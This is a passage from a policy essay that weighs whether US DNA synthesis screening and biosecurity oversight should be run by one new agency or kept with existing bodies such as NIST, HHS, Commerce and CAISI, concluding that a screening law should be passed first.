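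Some of the best specialists might not move to a new agency when their responsibilities do. NIST has experts in writing standards and testing products, the agriculture department has experts in crop and animal diseases, and the FBI has experts in investigating suspicious buyers. These specialists rely on colleagues who do related work. A small team of screening experts transferred out of NIST could lose contact with the people who test AI models there, just as design tools are making screening and model testing harder to separate. The new agency could instead direct specialists who stay where they are, but it would then depend on the coordination it was meant to replace.

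Concentrating authority in one agency also creates a single point of failure, as the events of May 2025 showed on a smaller scale. The research policy and the screening framework both depended on the White House, and one order put both in doubt on the same day. Neither had a replacement for more than 14 months. Companies could keep screening because they had their own protocol, which did not need anyone's permission. If one agency ran everything and a future president neglected it, much more could stop at once. Overlapping layers of governance, which Dietz and colleagues prefer, can reduce this risk because one layer can continue when another fails.

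Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture. An industry could influence one agency more easily than a dozen, because companies would have to win over only one set of officials. NTI's proposal adds to this risk by making the same agency responsible for innovation and oversight. An official who has promoted a new biotechnology centre may be slow to admit that its work is unsafe. The large DNA suppliers are right that competitors shouldn't profit from skipping checks, but they deserve some scrutiny too, because they could benefit from rules so expensive that small suppliers leave the market.

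Supporters of a single agency have reasonable answers to some of these objections. Companies can capture existing bodies too, and may find an obscure office easier to influence than a prominent agency with its own budget and public reports. Congress could protect an independent agency from sudden reversals by writing its duties into law, which a president cannot cancel by executive order. A scientist with a worrying result would know whom to call. Most importantly, an agency with legal power over both private and federally funded work could deal with problems that no existing body has the authority to address.

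That last advantage comes from the law, not from having one agency. Congress could give the Commerce Department the same reach for screening, as S. 3741 proposes. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate that a single agency would have introduced screening in 18 months also assumes that its leaders would have made screening a priority. HHS was already in charge of the guidance and did not make it a priority for most of 13 years. A single agency would probably have responded sooner to problems that no agency was responsible for, such as privately funded research and benchtop machines, but it would have revised the 2010 guidance sooner only if required to.

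NTI's proposed agency would also share responsibility for AI. NTI expects it to coordinate with CAISI, which would continue to test AI models. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic has proposed making developers of the most advanced models accountable to a government agency for biological and other catastrophic risks. If Congress agreed and chose CAISI, two agencies would still supervise a design tool connected to an AI agent, and they would need an agreed way to decide which acts first.

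Passing the screening law first therefore seems better. If Congress passed it in spring 2027 and followed NTI's timetable, suppliers would have binding rules by spring 2028 and a first review by 2030. Work under Section 6 could start at the same time, and its assessment would give Congress evidence about which responsibilities to combine. Under the present plan, federally funded researchers will already be buying from certified suppliers by then, so officials could also see whether NIST had the staff to run the system before asking it, or a new agency, to cover everyone else.
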